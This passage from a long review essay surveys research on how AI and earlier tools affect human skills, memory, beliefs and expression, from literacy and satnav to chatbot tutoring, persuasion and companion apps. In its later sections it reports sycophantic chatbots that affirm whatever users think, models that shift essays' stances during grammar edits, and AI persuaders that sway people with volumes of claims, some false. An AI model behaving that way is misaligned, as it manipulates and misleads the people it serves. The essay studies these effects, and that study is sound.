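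An individual brain changes much faster than that. Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene (*The emergence of the visual word form*, 2018) scanned ten six-year-olds six or seven times before and during their first year at school, and saw a response to written words emerge within months. For most of history, literacy spread slowly because schools, cheap books and reasons to read were scarce. Where a government supplied these, literacy could spread quickly through a whole population. By Soviet census figures, literacy in Uzbekistan among people aged 9 to 49 rose from about 12% in 1926 to nearly 79% in 1939. Officials had reasons to exaggerate, and many of the new readers could barely read, but even half that rise would be very fast. By contrast, the Vai script, which was not taught in schools, had reached only a minority of men after about 150 years.

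According to Glozman in *A reproduction of Luria's expedition to central Asia*, colleagues often advised Luria to repeat his study after 40 years, but he saw no point because he expected education to have evened out the differences he had recorded.

### The rise in IQ scores

Luria's interviews turned out to be useful in the debate over IQ. In 1984 James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand, showed that Americans had gained nearly 14 IQ points between 1932 and 1978. Publishers reset the average to 100 whenever they revise a test, which hides any gain. Flynn found the gain by studying people who had taken both an old and a new version of a test. They scored higher against the old norms. Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek (2015) later pooled results from nearly four million people in 31 countries and found an average gain of just under three points a decade. Gains were larger on unfamiliar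 puzzles than on tests of learned knowledge.

Three IQ points a decade adds up to 30 in a century, which, taken literally, means that an average person in 1900 would score about 70 by recent norms, close to the usual threshold for intellectual disability. Flynn thought that absurd, and looked for something narrower than general intelligence that could have risen so much. He argued that modern schooling and work had taught people to classify things and to reason about hypothetical cases, and he used Luria's villagers as an example of thinking without that training. Asked what a dog and a rabbit have in common, a person in 1900 might say that you use dogs to hunt rabbits, whereas full marks on the test go to the answer that both are mammals.

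The pattern of gains fits this explanation. Between 1947 and 2002, by Flynn's figures, American children gained about 24 points on questions about what two things have in common, but fewer than five each on arithmetic and vocabulary. A general improvement in the mind should have raised all three scores together. Some of the rise may reflect only test-taking skill, because people who grew up with multiple-choice tests know to guess when they are stuck.

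Practice at taking tests may not explain the whole rise in scores, though. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018) combined 42 data sets, several from countries that had raised the school leaving age, and estimated that each extra year of education adds between one and five IQ points. Better nutrition and fewer childhood infections could plausibly have improved the brain itself. The higher scores therefore probably reflect a large change in habits of thought and some smaller, disputed change in basic abilities, and no single technology caused the rise.

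In some countries the gains have stopped or reversed. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg (2018) found that the test scores of Norwegian military conscripts rose for men born up to the mid-1970s and then fell. The same rise and fall appeared among brothers, so a change in which families have more children can't explain it. Something in the men's upbringing, schooling or daily lives must have changed. In the United States, Elizabeth Dworak and colleagues (2023) studied about 394,000 adults who took an online test between 2006 and 2018. Scores fell in verbal and abstract reasoning but rose in mentally rotating shapes. The volunteers in 2018 may have differed from those in 2006, or tried less hard. Both sets of results predate ChatGPT, so a further fall in the late 2020s would not by itself be evidence that AI caused it.

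### Taxi drivers and satellite navigation

Studies of single tools and skills give clearer evidence, but of smaller changes. London taxi drivers must memorise about 25,000 streets to qualify for a full licence, which usually takes three or four years. Katherine Woollett and Eleanor Maguire (2011) scanned the brains of 79 trainees at the start of their training, and of 31 people who were not training. Three to four years later, they rescanned 39 trainees who had qualified and 20 who had not. Only those who had qualified showed growth in the rear part of the hippocampus, a structure important for memory and navigation.

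The groups had looked alike at the outset, so the successful trainees probably did not begin with larger hippocampi, though their brains might still have been more prone to grow. The newly qualified drivers had become better at judging distances between London landmarks but did worse than the comparison group at redrawing a complicated figure from memory. Years of intense practice had built a skill and measurably changed the brain, but had not improved spatial memory in general.

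Satellite navigation lets a driver skip that practice. Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot (2020) tested 50 regular drivers and found that those who had used it more over their lives had worse spatial memory when they had to find their way without it. They retested 13 of the drivers three years later, and heavier use in between went with a steeper decline. Heavy users did not report a poorer sense of direction to begin with, which counts against the simplest alternative explanation, that poor navigators use satnav more. But the follow-up group was very small, and the researchers did not assign anyone to use or avoid satnav. If the effect is real, it is mostly deskilling. It would reach the third level only if the drivers also became worse at spatial tasks unrelated to finding a route.

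### Calculators and search engines

Calculators worried parents and teachers for much the same reason, but the evidence on their effects is more favorable. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on AI and human skill, cites two meta-analyses (statistical summaries of many studies), one from 1986 covering 79 classroom studies and one from 2003 covering 54. Both found that calculators tended to improve students' calculation and problem-solving.

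In the 1986 analysis, Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart found an exception in the fourth grade, at about age nine, when sustained calculator use seemed to hold back basic skills. In the 2003 analysis, Aimee Ellington found the clearest gains where students could also use calculators in the test. Where they couldn't, the results were mixed, though she found no harm. Teachers also went on teaching these pupils arithmetic, so the studies are good evidence that people can use a tool and keep a skill they still practise, but weaker evidence about adults who stop practising altogether.

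The "Google effect" is the supposed tendency to forget information that a computer will store. Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner (2011) asked people to type 40 pieces of trivia into a computer. The half who believed the computer would save what they typed later remembered less of it than those who believed it would erase everything. In another experiment, people who had just faced hard questions were slower to name the colour of computer-related words such as "Google", as if they were already thinking of looking up the answers.

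In 2018 the Social Sciences Replication Project, a large effort to retest published findings, repeated the colour-naming experiment and did not find the effect. Margondai and colleagues note that parts of the original work have repeatedly failed to replicate, and they do not rely on it. The saving experiment has replicated somewhat better. Dana-Lis Schooler and Benjamin Storm (2021) found that people remembered saved material less well, but only when they had reason to trust the saving process. Relying on a record they trust would be sensible, and it is very different from having a weaker memory.

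### Digital technology in old age

Older adults who use digital technology tend to have better cognitive health than those who don't, the opposite of what we might expect if everyday use damaged basic abilities. *A meta-analysis of technology use and cognitive aging* (Benge and Scullin, 2025) combined 57 studies of 411,430 adults, whose average age at the start was about 69. People who used digital technology had 58% lower odds of cognitive impairment. If 20 in every 100 non-users were impaired, for example, about 10 in every 100 users would be. In studies that followed people over time, users' rate of cognitive decline was 26% lower.

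The association remained after adjusting for wealth, health and education, and when the analysis included only the best-rated studies. Cause could still run the other way, since a person in the early stages of dementia may give up email because it is confusing, years before a doctor diagnoses them. Benge and Scullin say that researchers still need to test both directions.

The result makes large, general damage to older users look unlikely, and it concerns third-level abilities, which most research on single tools doesn't measure. But these people learned to read, calculate and find their way before they owned a computer, and many had to work to master an unfamiliar machine. We can't assume that a child who starts using a chatbot at six will age in the same way.

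### Size, speed and what may be different about AI

The large changes in this record came from tools combined with institutions. Learning a script for letters and lists changed the Vai very little, but learning one in school, along with years of practice at abstract problems, changed how people reasoned. Rising IQ scores followed decades of longer schooling, better health and more abstract work. When only a single tool changed, as with the calculator or the search engine, the measured effects mostly stayed close to the task it took over. By that precedent, a chatbot could have a large effect if it were built into school and work from childhood, but would have a small one if people used it only for occasional errands.

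Individuals can change within months or a few years, but populations have usually taken generations because the tools and the teaching spread slowly. Chatbots have already reached a large share of people in rich countries, so most of that delay may not apply there, but children still take years to grow up. A child who was five in 2023 will be eighteen in 2036, and until about then no country will have adults who learned to read, write and argue with a chatbot always available. Even if the effects are large, good evidence of them is very unlikely before the mid-2030s.

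Older tools may also be a poor guide to AI's effects on the mind. Margondai and colleagues argue that earlier tools took over storage and calculation but left people to compose their own thoughts, while AI can do the composing as well. Someone who uses a calculator to dispute a gas bill still has to decide what to add up, what the total proves and how to word the complaint. A chatbot can do all of that from a photograph of the bill. If people learn to reason by composing arguments, leaving that to AI might weaken their reasoning, a much more general skill than arithmetic.

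The paper presents this as a hypothesis, supported so far only by early studies of AI users that have serious limitations. The contrast with older tools is also less sharp than it sounds. Satellite navigation stores a map, but it also chooses the route and leaves the driver to follow instructions. That makes it a closer precedent for a chatbot than the calculator is. Of the cases covered here, it also has the most direct evidence of a lost ability, though that evidence comes from very few drivers.

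## Does using AI change people's own skills, memory and persistence?

People need practice to learn a skill and to keep it. A teenager who copies a chatbot's working into her algebra homework finishes sooner, but she solves fewer equations herself. She also doesn't have to recall the method, and recalling something is one of the best ways to remember it later. If the chatbot's working is right, she never makes the mistake that would have shown her which step she had misunderstood.

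Long before chatbots, psychologists had good evidence that the effort of recalling something helps people remember it. Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke (2006) had students read a short passage and then either reread it or write down what they remembered. Five minutes later, the students who had reread it remembered slightly more. A week later, they remembered 42% of it, while those who had practised recalling it remembered 56%. Reading a chatbot's explanation, however clear, is more like rereading than recalling.

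The same chatbot could also make the teenager better at algebra. At eleven at night it can check her attempt, find the dropped minus sign and give a hint without finishing the problem. Human tutors do much the same, and they are effective. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) cites a pooled gain of 0.29 standard deviations from structured tutoring programmes. A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread, and a gain of 0.29 would move a pupil from the middle of a class of 100 up about eleven places.

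We can tell whether a student's own ability has changed only by testing her without AI, because homework she does with a chatbot shows what the two can do together. The most useful studies do this, preferably after a delay. Some studies look at deskilling, where people lose a skill they had, and others at people failing to acquire a skill in the first place. Most of the experiments are about learning, because students are easier to recruit than professionals such as surgeons.

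### Hints and answers in school mathematics

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the best-known experiments, which involved nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, then the pupils practised problems and sat an exam without help. During the practice, some classes had only their notes and textbook. Others had either a plain chatbot based on GPT-4 or a tutoring version that gave hints instead of answers.

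During practice, pupils scored 48% higher with the plain chatbot than with books alone, and 127% higher with the tutoring version. In the exam, the plain-chatbot group scored 17% lower than the books-only group. The tutoring group did about as well as the books-only group, so the hints seem to have prevented the harm but produced no gain that lasted until the exam. Pupils who had used the plain chatbot didn't realise they had learned less.

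The two chatbots differed in accuracy as well as hints. Teachers had supplied the tutoring version with correct solutions and common mistakes, while the plain version got about half of the problems wrong. Wrong answers may have caused some of the harm, and a current model would make far fewer errors in school mathematics. The exam also came straight after the practice, so it didn't measure what the pupils remembered a month later.

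### A quarter of an hour with fractions

Wrong answers from the AI can't be the whole explanation, because an assistant with the right answers produced a similar result. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave American adults an assistant based on GPT-5 and supplied with the solution to every problem. In their first experiment, 354 people tried 12 fraction problems with or without it. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. People who had used the AI solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for people who had worked alone. They also skipped 20%, compared with 11%. There was no penalty for wrong answers, so the researchers treated skipping as giving up.

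This first comparison was slightly unfair. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but weak participants with AI could pass that check by copying. A second experiment, with 667 people, removed this bias by using an unaided pretest. The gap shrank, with those who had used AI solving 71% and the others 77%. The difference in skipping, 10% against 7%, could easily have been chance. A third experiment, with 201 people, used reading comprehension. Those who had used AI answered 76% of the final questions correctly and skipped 8%, while the others answered 89% correctly and skipped 1%.

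Lack of practice explains the AI users' lower scores more simply than lost skill does, since people don't forget how to add fractions in fifteen minutes. The comparison group had just practised a dozen problems, while many of the AI users had copied their answers. The skipping is harder to explain. Liu and colleagues suggest that once people have watched a machine solve a problem in seconds, solving one by hand feels slower and harder. The AI users may also just have been annoyed at losing the AI, and they would earn the same if they skipped problems. The researchers tested everyone immediately, so the effect might last less than an hour.

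*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) used a similar task with 704 British adults and found less harm. People who had practised with AI solved 62% of six unaided problems, compared with 65% for those who had practised without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a sizeable loss or a gain. The assistant gave full answers only to people who asked for them, and fewer than 40% ever did. In the second American experiment, by contrast, 61% of those with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers. The British participants also knew they would later be tested without AI.

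In both studies, people who asked for answers did worst. Among the British participants, the odds of solving a test problem were 32% lower for each extra 10 percentage points of practice problems that someone handed over to the assistant. But people chose how to use the assistant, and weaker students may ask for answers more often, so asking may not have caused the lower scores. The American results give a reason to suspect this. In the second experiment, 37 people who had access to the AI but said they didn't use it solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% in the comparison group, although both groups had worked unaided. The 37 non-users were probably better at fractions, or more motivated, from the start.

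The British researchers also tested a way to change how people used the assistant, this time assigning people at random. After each problem, some participants saw a short message about how much of the work they had handed over and what that meant for their practice. These participants asked for fewer full answers and did better in the test than those who saw no message. This is better evidence that the way people use AI affects what they learn. But the participants who saw the message still scored about the same as people who had practised without AI. Awarding fewer points for answers that relied on AI had no clear effect on how often people asked for full answers or on their test scores.

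### Essays, code and meal plans

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), a preprint by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, popularized the phrase "cognitive debt". The researchers had 54 people from universities around Boston write short essays in three sessions while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity (electroencephalography, or EEG). A third used ChatGPT, a third used a search engine and a third used neither. The ChatGPT users showed the weakest coordination between brain regions. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just produced, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups.

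Neither result shows that anyone's memory or brain had got worse. People find it hard to quote sentences they didn't compose, and someone who leaves the composing to a machine has less to do, which should show up on an EEG. The claim of a lasting debt depends mostly on a fourth session, for which only 18 people returned. Nine who had been using ChatGPT now wrote without it, and their brain activity still differed from that of people who had always written alone. But that group had already practised writing unaided in three sessions, while the nine were doing it for the first time in the study. Lack of practice, rather than lasting harm, could explain the difference.

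A critique, *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2026), adds that the sample was small for the number of comparisons the researchers made, especially in the fourth session. That makes a statistically significant result less likely to be real. The critique also points out that the preprint reports in one place that people who switched from ChatGPT to writing alone quoted their essays more accurately than people who switched the other way, but reports the opposite in its discussion.

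Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested learning more directly in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), a study done at Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools. They asked 52 software developers, mostly junior, to complete two tasks with a programming library that was new to them, and gave half of them an AI assistant. The assisted developers were not significantly faster on average, and in a quiz afterwards, with no AI, they scored 50% while the others scored 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, perhaps because the developers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. The sample was small, and the quiz came straight after the tasks.

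Quizzes given immediately after studying can't measure forgetting. André Barcaui (2025) had 120 undergraduates study a topic with ChatGPT or by ordinary methods, then gave them a surprise test 45 days later. The ChatGPT users averaged 57.5% and the others 68.5%. The delay was longer than in most of these experiments, and the result suggests that the disadvantage of using ChatGPT doesn't always disappear once people have had time to forget the easy parts.

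The effect of using AI also depends on what people would do without it. *Learning by Chatting?* (Mittal, Blodgett and Liao, 2026) compared ChatGPT with Google Search, with Google's AI summaries switched off. Participants spent at least ten minutes a day for eight days learning about nutrition and meal planning. The ChatGPT group did worse on average in the final test, particularly on questions that required judgment, such as which of two meal plans was healthier. Participants' diaries suggest this was because ChatGPT chose the information for them and often offered a ready-made plan without explaining the principles behind it, while people using Google had to compare pages and decide what to trust. This suggests that search engines leave more of the thinking to their users than chatbots do, though both save effort.

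### When AI helped people learn

Contractor and Reyes got nearly the opposite result from Shen and Tamkin with a similar design. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half could use ChatGPT. On a test without AI straight afterwards, those students scored about 63.5%, against 56.3% for the rest. A week later they still scored higher, at about 54% against 50%, though a gap that size would turn up by chance about once in fifteen experiments. They also wrote somewhat better essays without AI then, but that difference was similarly uncertain.

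The evidence for the immediate gain has weaknesses. The test had only five questions, and more students in the AI group broke the rules during it. Leaving out those who admitted this cuts the gain by nearly half. But nobody seems to have cheated a week later, so cheating can't explain the later scores.

The results of the two experiments may differ because participants had different goals. Shen and Tamkin's developers had code to finish, while Contractor and Reyes told their students that the main task was to learn and that they would take tests. In the chat logs, 61% of the students who used ChatGPT worked with it, mainly by asking for explanations, and only 9% had it do the work for them. Those 9% submitted better essays on the day, but they had lost their advantage when they wrote without AI a week later. The groups are small and the students chose how to use ChatGPT, so this comparison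 has the same problem as the one between people who asked for answers and people who asked for hints.

Both groups also spent about the same time on the task, but students with ChatGPT spent less of it writing and more reading and searching. At home, a student who saves fifteen minutes on an essay can stop working, so she might learn more per minute with a chatbot but less overall.

Some of the largest gains come from AI that instructors have set up for teaching. Greg Kestin and colleagues (2025) gave 194 Harvard students two physics lessons, one in class and one at home with an AI tutor that took them through problems a step at a time. Tests right after each lesson showed that the students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, and in less time. In Nigeria, Martín De Simone and colleagues (2025) ran six weeks of after-school English sessions in which teachers guided pupils through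 work with Microsoft's Copilot. These pupils scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher on a written test than a comparison group. But the comparison group had no after-school sessions, so the extra hours with a teacher may explain part of the gain.

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, with 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied science and mathematics. Instructors designed AI tools for their own courses, and the researchers randomly assigned classes to start using them either immediately or a term later. Some instructors built tutors that asked questions before giving answers, some set up role-play with simulated clients, and many built tools to help students find course materials. On exams without AI, typically supervised ones on paper, the tools raised students' scores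 by 0.32 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.06 to 0.59. Course records and evaluations showed no change in students' engagement or satisfaction.

The trial is strong evidence that courses can use AI without weakening students' unaided performance, and can even improve it. It doesn't show which tools helped. Part of the gain could come from the redesign, because an instructor who spends weeks designing exercises may also teach better. The trial also doesn't compare using AI with not using it, because students in the other classes could presumably still open ChatGPT on their own.

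Two pooled analyses from 2026 found modest average learning gains. Contractor and Reyes combined 24 estimates from 14 other experiments and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations (range 0.08 to 0.29). *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies of people learning to program, with 1,069 participants. The average gain was 0.14, but the range ran from a loss of 0.18 to a gain of 0.47, so the true effect could be zero.

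These results are compatible, although one could be reported as showing that AI improves learning and the other as showing that it doesn't. The averages also hide large differences between studies, since a tool that gives hints and a tool that gives answers can have opposite effects. In three of the ten programming studies, the students with AI could still use it in the exam, so their scores can't show what they would know without it. Whether students could use AI in the exam was the most important source of variation that the researchers found.

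### Doctors and other professionals

The most widely cited evidence of experts losing a skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

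If the doctors had come to depend on the highlighting and looked less carefully, this would be rapid deskilling in people who had each performed more than 2,000 of these examinations. But the study was observational, and the patients in the two periods may have differed. The centres also did many more examinations in the second period, so the doctors may have been busier. Even with the AI on, the detection rate was only about 25%, lower than before the AI was introduced. This suggests that something other than lost skill had changed, though it doesn't rule out deskilling too.

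*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2026) reports a year-long study of cancer specialists who used AI. By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists, who plan how to deliver radiation to a tumour, said they had become slower and less skilled at planning by hand. Others adopted routines to keep their intuition sharp. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the long-term effects of chatbots, cites the study as evidence that expertise gradually eroded. That fits what the dosimetrists said, and they were well placed to notice a decline in their own work, but their impressions are weaker evidence than a timed test of manual planning would be.

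Some other professionals have kept part of the benefit of AI when working without it. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025) studied customer-support agents who received suggested replies from an AI system. When the system went down, agents who had been using it still worked faster than they did before they first had it, which suggests they had learned from its replies. Contractor and Reyes also cite a 2026 experiment by David Autor and colleagues, in which using an AI drafting assistant improved senior patent lawyers' later unaided work but not junior lawyers'. Perhaps senior lawyers can recognise a good suggestion and work out why it is good, while junior lawyers can only accept it. If so, less experienced people would benefit less from working with AI, even though they have more to learn.

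### Minutes, months and single skills

Most of these experiments involve minutes or weeks of AI use and a test on the same day. Even the trial across 19 universities, which ran for three semesters, measured what students learned over a single term. The study of cancer specialists lasted a year, but its evidence of lost skill is self-reported. Researchers therefore know a fair amount about what people learn from a task when AI does part of it, but very little about how ten years of such use would affect them.

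Nearly all of the effects are on skills and knowledge, the first of the four levels of change. They can be serious, since patients could die if doctors get worse at detecting growths during colonoscopies, but they aren't fundamental changes to the mind. Being less willing to persist would count as a change in habits of thought, the second level, if it lasted and spread to other activities. Liu and colleagues measured persistence over three problems of the same kind that people had just been practising, which doesn't show whether the effect would last or spread.

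None of these experiments shows a change in basic cognitive abilities. Reading comprehension comes closest, because it draws on reasoning and working memory, but a lower score minutes after losing an AI assistant could easily reflect less effort. To show a third-level change, researchers would have to test regular AI users and similar people who had gone without AI on unfamiliar kinds of problems, and find a difference between them.

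That comparison will be difficult to make over several years. Supervisors can keep a volunteer away from ChatGPT for 35 minutes, but they can't keep a random half of a school's students away from it until graduation. Researchers will probably have to compare institutions that adopt AI at different times. The universities in the trial could make some classes wait a term, but several years would be much harder to enforce. Without a wait that long, long-term studies will have the same weakness as the colonoscopy study, because people who use AI a lot will differ in many other ways from people who don't.

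## Does using AI change what people believe and how they express themselves?

People can keep all their skills and still come to judge, speak or believe differently because of the AI they use. This could happen through a feedback loop, for example. Suppose a company trains software on the scores its recruiters gave to past applicants, and the recruiters slightly undervalued people with regional accents. The software learns this bias and applies it more consistently than any recruiter did. New recruiters see its scores every day and start to give applicants with regional accents lower scores too. The next version, trained on those recruiters' scores, learns a larger bias than the first.

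### Sad faces and a biased machine

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested the idea by showing 50 people sets of twelve faces, each set for half a second, and asking whether the set looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained a neural network on these answers, and it chose "more sad" for 65% of new sets.

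The network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were noisy. People were right only 63% of the time, so the faces were a poor guide to each person's answer, and the network could improve its predictions by choosing the more common answer more often. Glickman and Sharot checked this by training the network on almost perfectly accurate answers with the same three-point bias, and it reproduced the bias without enlarging it. When they trained it on random answers with that bias, it classified every set of faces as sad.

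Another 50 people then did the task alongside the network. In each of 300 trials, they gave their own answer, saw the network's and could change their minds. Beforehand, they had chosen "more sad" 49.9% of the time. The share of their first answers that were "more sad" rose from 50.7% in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last. They gave those answers before seeing the network's, so they had learned its bias rather than copied its answers.

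Participants' bias did not grow when they saw answers from people instead of the network. Those people had studied the first group's answers and chose "more sad" about 55% of the time. Participants also changed their answer in 33% of disagreements with the AI, but in only 11% of disagreements with a person. Trust explains part of the difference. When the researchers presented the network as a person, participants ended at 55%, compared with 61% when it was presented as an AI.

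A similar shift appeared with Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator that depicted financial managers as White men 85% of the time. People were asked which of six faces was most likely to be a financial manager. After looking at Stable Diffusion's pictures, they chose the White man 38% of the time, up from 32%. AI can also improve judgement. In a task about moving dots, an accurate algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points, again in answers they gave before seeing the algorithm's answers.

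Glickman and Sharot did not test whether the bias lasted. People also have no settled view about a face they saw for half a second, so they have little reason to resist confident advice. In the main experiments, the researchers did not train a second network on the shifted answers, so they showed a single round of the feedback loop rather than a bias that keeps growing.

### Words people pick up from chatbots

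Early versions of ChatGPT used some words unusually often, such as "delve", "boast" and "meticulous". A chatbot may have written these words when they appear in an essay, but someone who says them in unscripted conversation has chosen them.

Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, searched podcasts for words that ChatGPT favours, and have since extended the work to about 825,000 episodes of mostly spontaneous talk. They compared each word's use with a forecast based on words that had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release but that ChatGPT doesn't favour. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in 44% more science and technology episodes than forecast.

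Use of "delve" then fell to 15% below the forecast. By that time people had begun to joke about the word as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models used it less. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", which attracted less attention, stayed above their forecasts.

An experiment with 496 people supports the view that chatbots caused the rise. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" rather than "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures aloud. They used a word 58% of the time if the chatbot had used it, and 23% of the time if the chatbot had used its synonym. Only 15 participants noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary. Yakura and colleagues point out that people influence each other's wording about as much as the chatbot did.

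### Essays that drift the same way

Chatbots have a more obvious effect on writing, because they can supply the text. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026), 100 Americans wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. The researchers let 55 of them use a chatbot however they liked, and about half of those relied on it heavily. Compared with people who had no chatbot, heavy users were 69% more likely to produce an essay that took neither side. They also used half as many pronouns and made fewer arguments from personal experience. Heavy users said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as people without a chatbot were with theirs. People who used the chatbot only for information or advice wrote much like those who had none.

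Heavy users chose to rely on the chatbot, so they may have had weaker opinions about money to begin with. A second part of the study avoids this problem. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 student essays on self-driving cars from 2021, each with an expert's comments and the student's own revision. They gave the drafts and comments to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The students had made small changes in different directions, while all three models made larger changes that shifted the essays towards support for self-driving cars. This happened to some extent even when the researchers asked only for grammar corrections. One student had concluded that perhaps America was not ready for the cars. In the corrected version, America was not ready "until we can implement them efficiently".

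None of this shows what the writers believed. A student who hands in an essay that takes no side may still have a firm opinion. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) had about 1,500 people write a short post on whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them a writing assistant that favoured one side. The assistant influenced both the posts and the opinions people gave in a survey afterwards.

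### AI against champion debaters

Researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI, have compared AI with highly skilled human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), members of the public rated a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Ordinary people recruited online moved opinion by about 5 points more than a chat about something unrelated did. The difference was about 8 points for elite debaters, four of them world champions, and about 13 for AI.

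Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them narrowed its lead but did not remove it. But when the researchers limited the AI to messages as short and slow as the debaters' own, it did no better than the coached debaters. At full speed it made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation, compared with 12 when limited. The total number of claims was a better predictor of how far people's views moved than the number of accurate claims, and people were poor at telling which claims were false.

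The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In a separate experiment, AI persuaded people to give much more of a £1 bonus to charity than professional fundraisers did, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

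Some shifts last longer. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) had people discuss a conspiracy theory they believed with a version of GPT-4. Their belief fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered two months later. The effect may have lasted because the chatbot answered each person's own reasons for believing the theory, but Hackenburg and colleagues also waited much longer to follow up.

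### Companion chatbots

Chatbots might change people more if people treat them as friends. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 2,028 British adults. A third of them had used AI for companionship, social contact or emotional support in the previous year, mostly through general chatbots such as ChatGPT.

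Controlled trials have found that chatting with AI has little overall effect on loneliness. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika, a companion app, or playing word games. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or relationships. Kirk and colleagues found no discernible benefit to psychological or social health after four weeks.

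Heavy users may fare worse. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a four-week trial with 981 people. According to *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of research on such chatbots, heavy or emotional use in that trial was associated with more loneliness and reliance, though some people got short-term relief. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the longest study here, surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who were more involved with their chatbots at the second survey spent less time with others in person and had slightly lower well-being. But the study measured all three at the same time, so people may have turned to chatbots because they were seeing less of their friends. In *Companionship-oriented conversational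 AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, a survey in Guangzhou, people who used AI for company were less lonely, though among these users the more dependent ones were lonelier. Because this was a single survey, it can't show whether AI use caused these differences.

The evidence on dependence is also mixed. Kirk and colleagues adjusted a model's internal activity to make versions that ranged from cold to very friendly. At first people found the friendly versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was only 4. Over the same month, people grew sadder about their conversations ending, and their sadness grew faster with the friendly versions. Most of the increase came in the last week, when they were about to lose access. Psychologists associate dependence with wanting something more while enjoying it less. But in a follow-up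 four weeks after the Replika trial ended, word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026).

Companions could also change what people expect of each other. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss personal problems with an AI every other day for three weeks. Some used a sycophantic version, which supported whatever they thought, and others used a neutral one. The sycophantic group ended up less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent as much time with other people. In a separate experiment, a single conversation with the sycophantic version led people to expect that it would take more effort for a friend or partner to understand them. These differences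 are small, but when the researchers offered a choice of three styles, 55% of people picked the sycophantic one.

Some people in relationships with AI notice the change themselves. One man interviewed for *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) said he now wanted a partner who was "a little more obedient". The risk may be greater for vulnerable users. Dohnány and colleagues argue that a chatbot's tendencies and a user's own biases can reinforce each other over long conversations, strengthening false beliefs and in extreme cases contributing to psychiatric illness. This explanation still needs testing.

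### Small shifts and shared sources

These effects fall far short of a change in how people think. Someone who starts saying "mug" instead of "cup" still has the same thoughts about her coffee. People have always borrowed words from friends and from television, and what happened to "delve" suggests that they can drop a word once they associate it with AI. Yakura and colleagues leave open whether ways of thinking spread as words do. The experiment with faces comes closer to showing a change in thinking, because people's own judgements changed, but these were snap judgements about strangers' faces.

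Preachers, advertisers and canvassers have long changed people's opinions, and AI beat the debaters by doing the same thing faster. Changing one's opinion after hearing an argument is also a normal part of thinking. To change habits of thought as much as literacy did, AI would have to alter how people form opinions, for example by making them less willing to check a claim or listen to a friend who disagrees.

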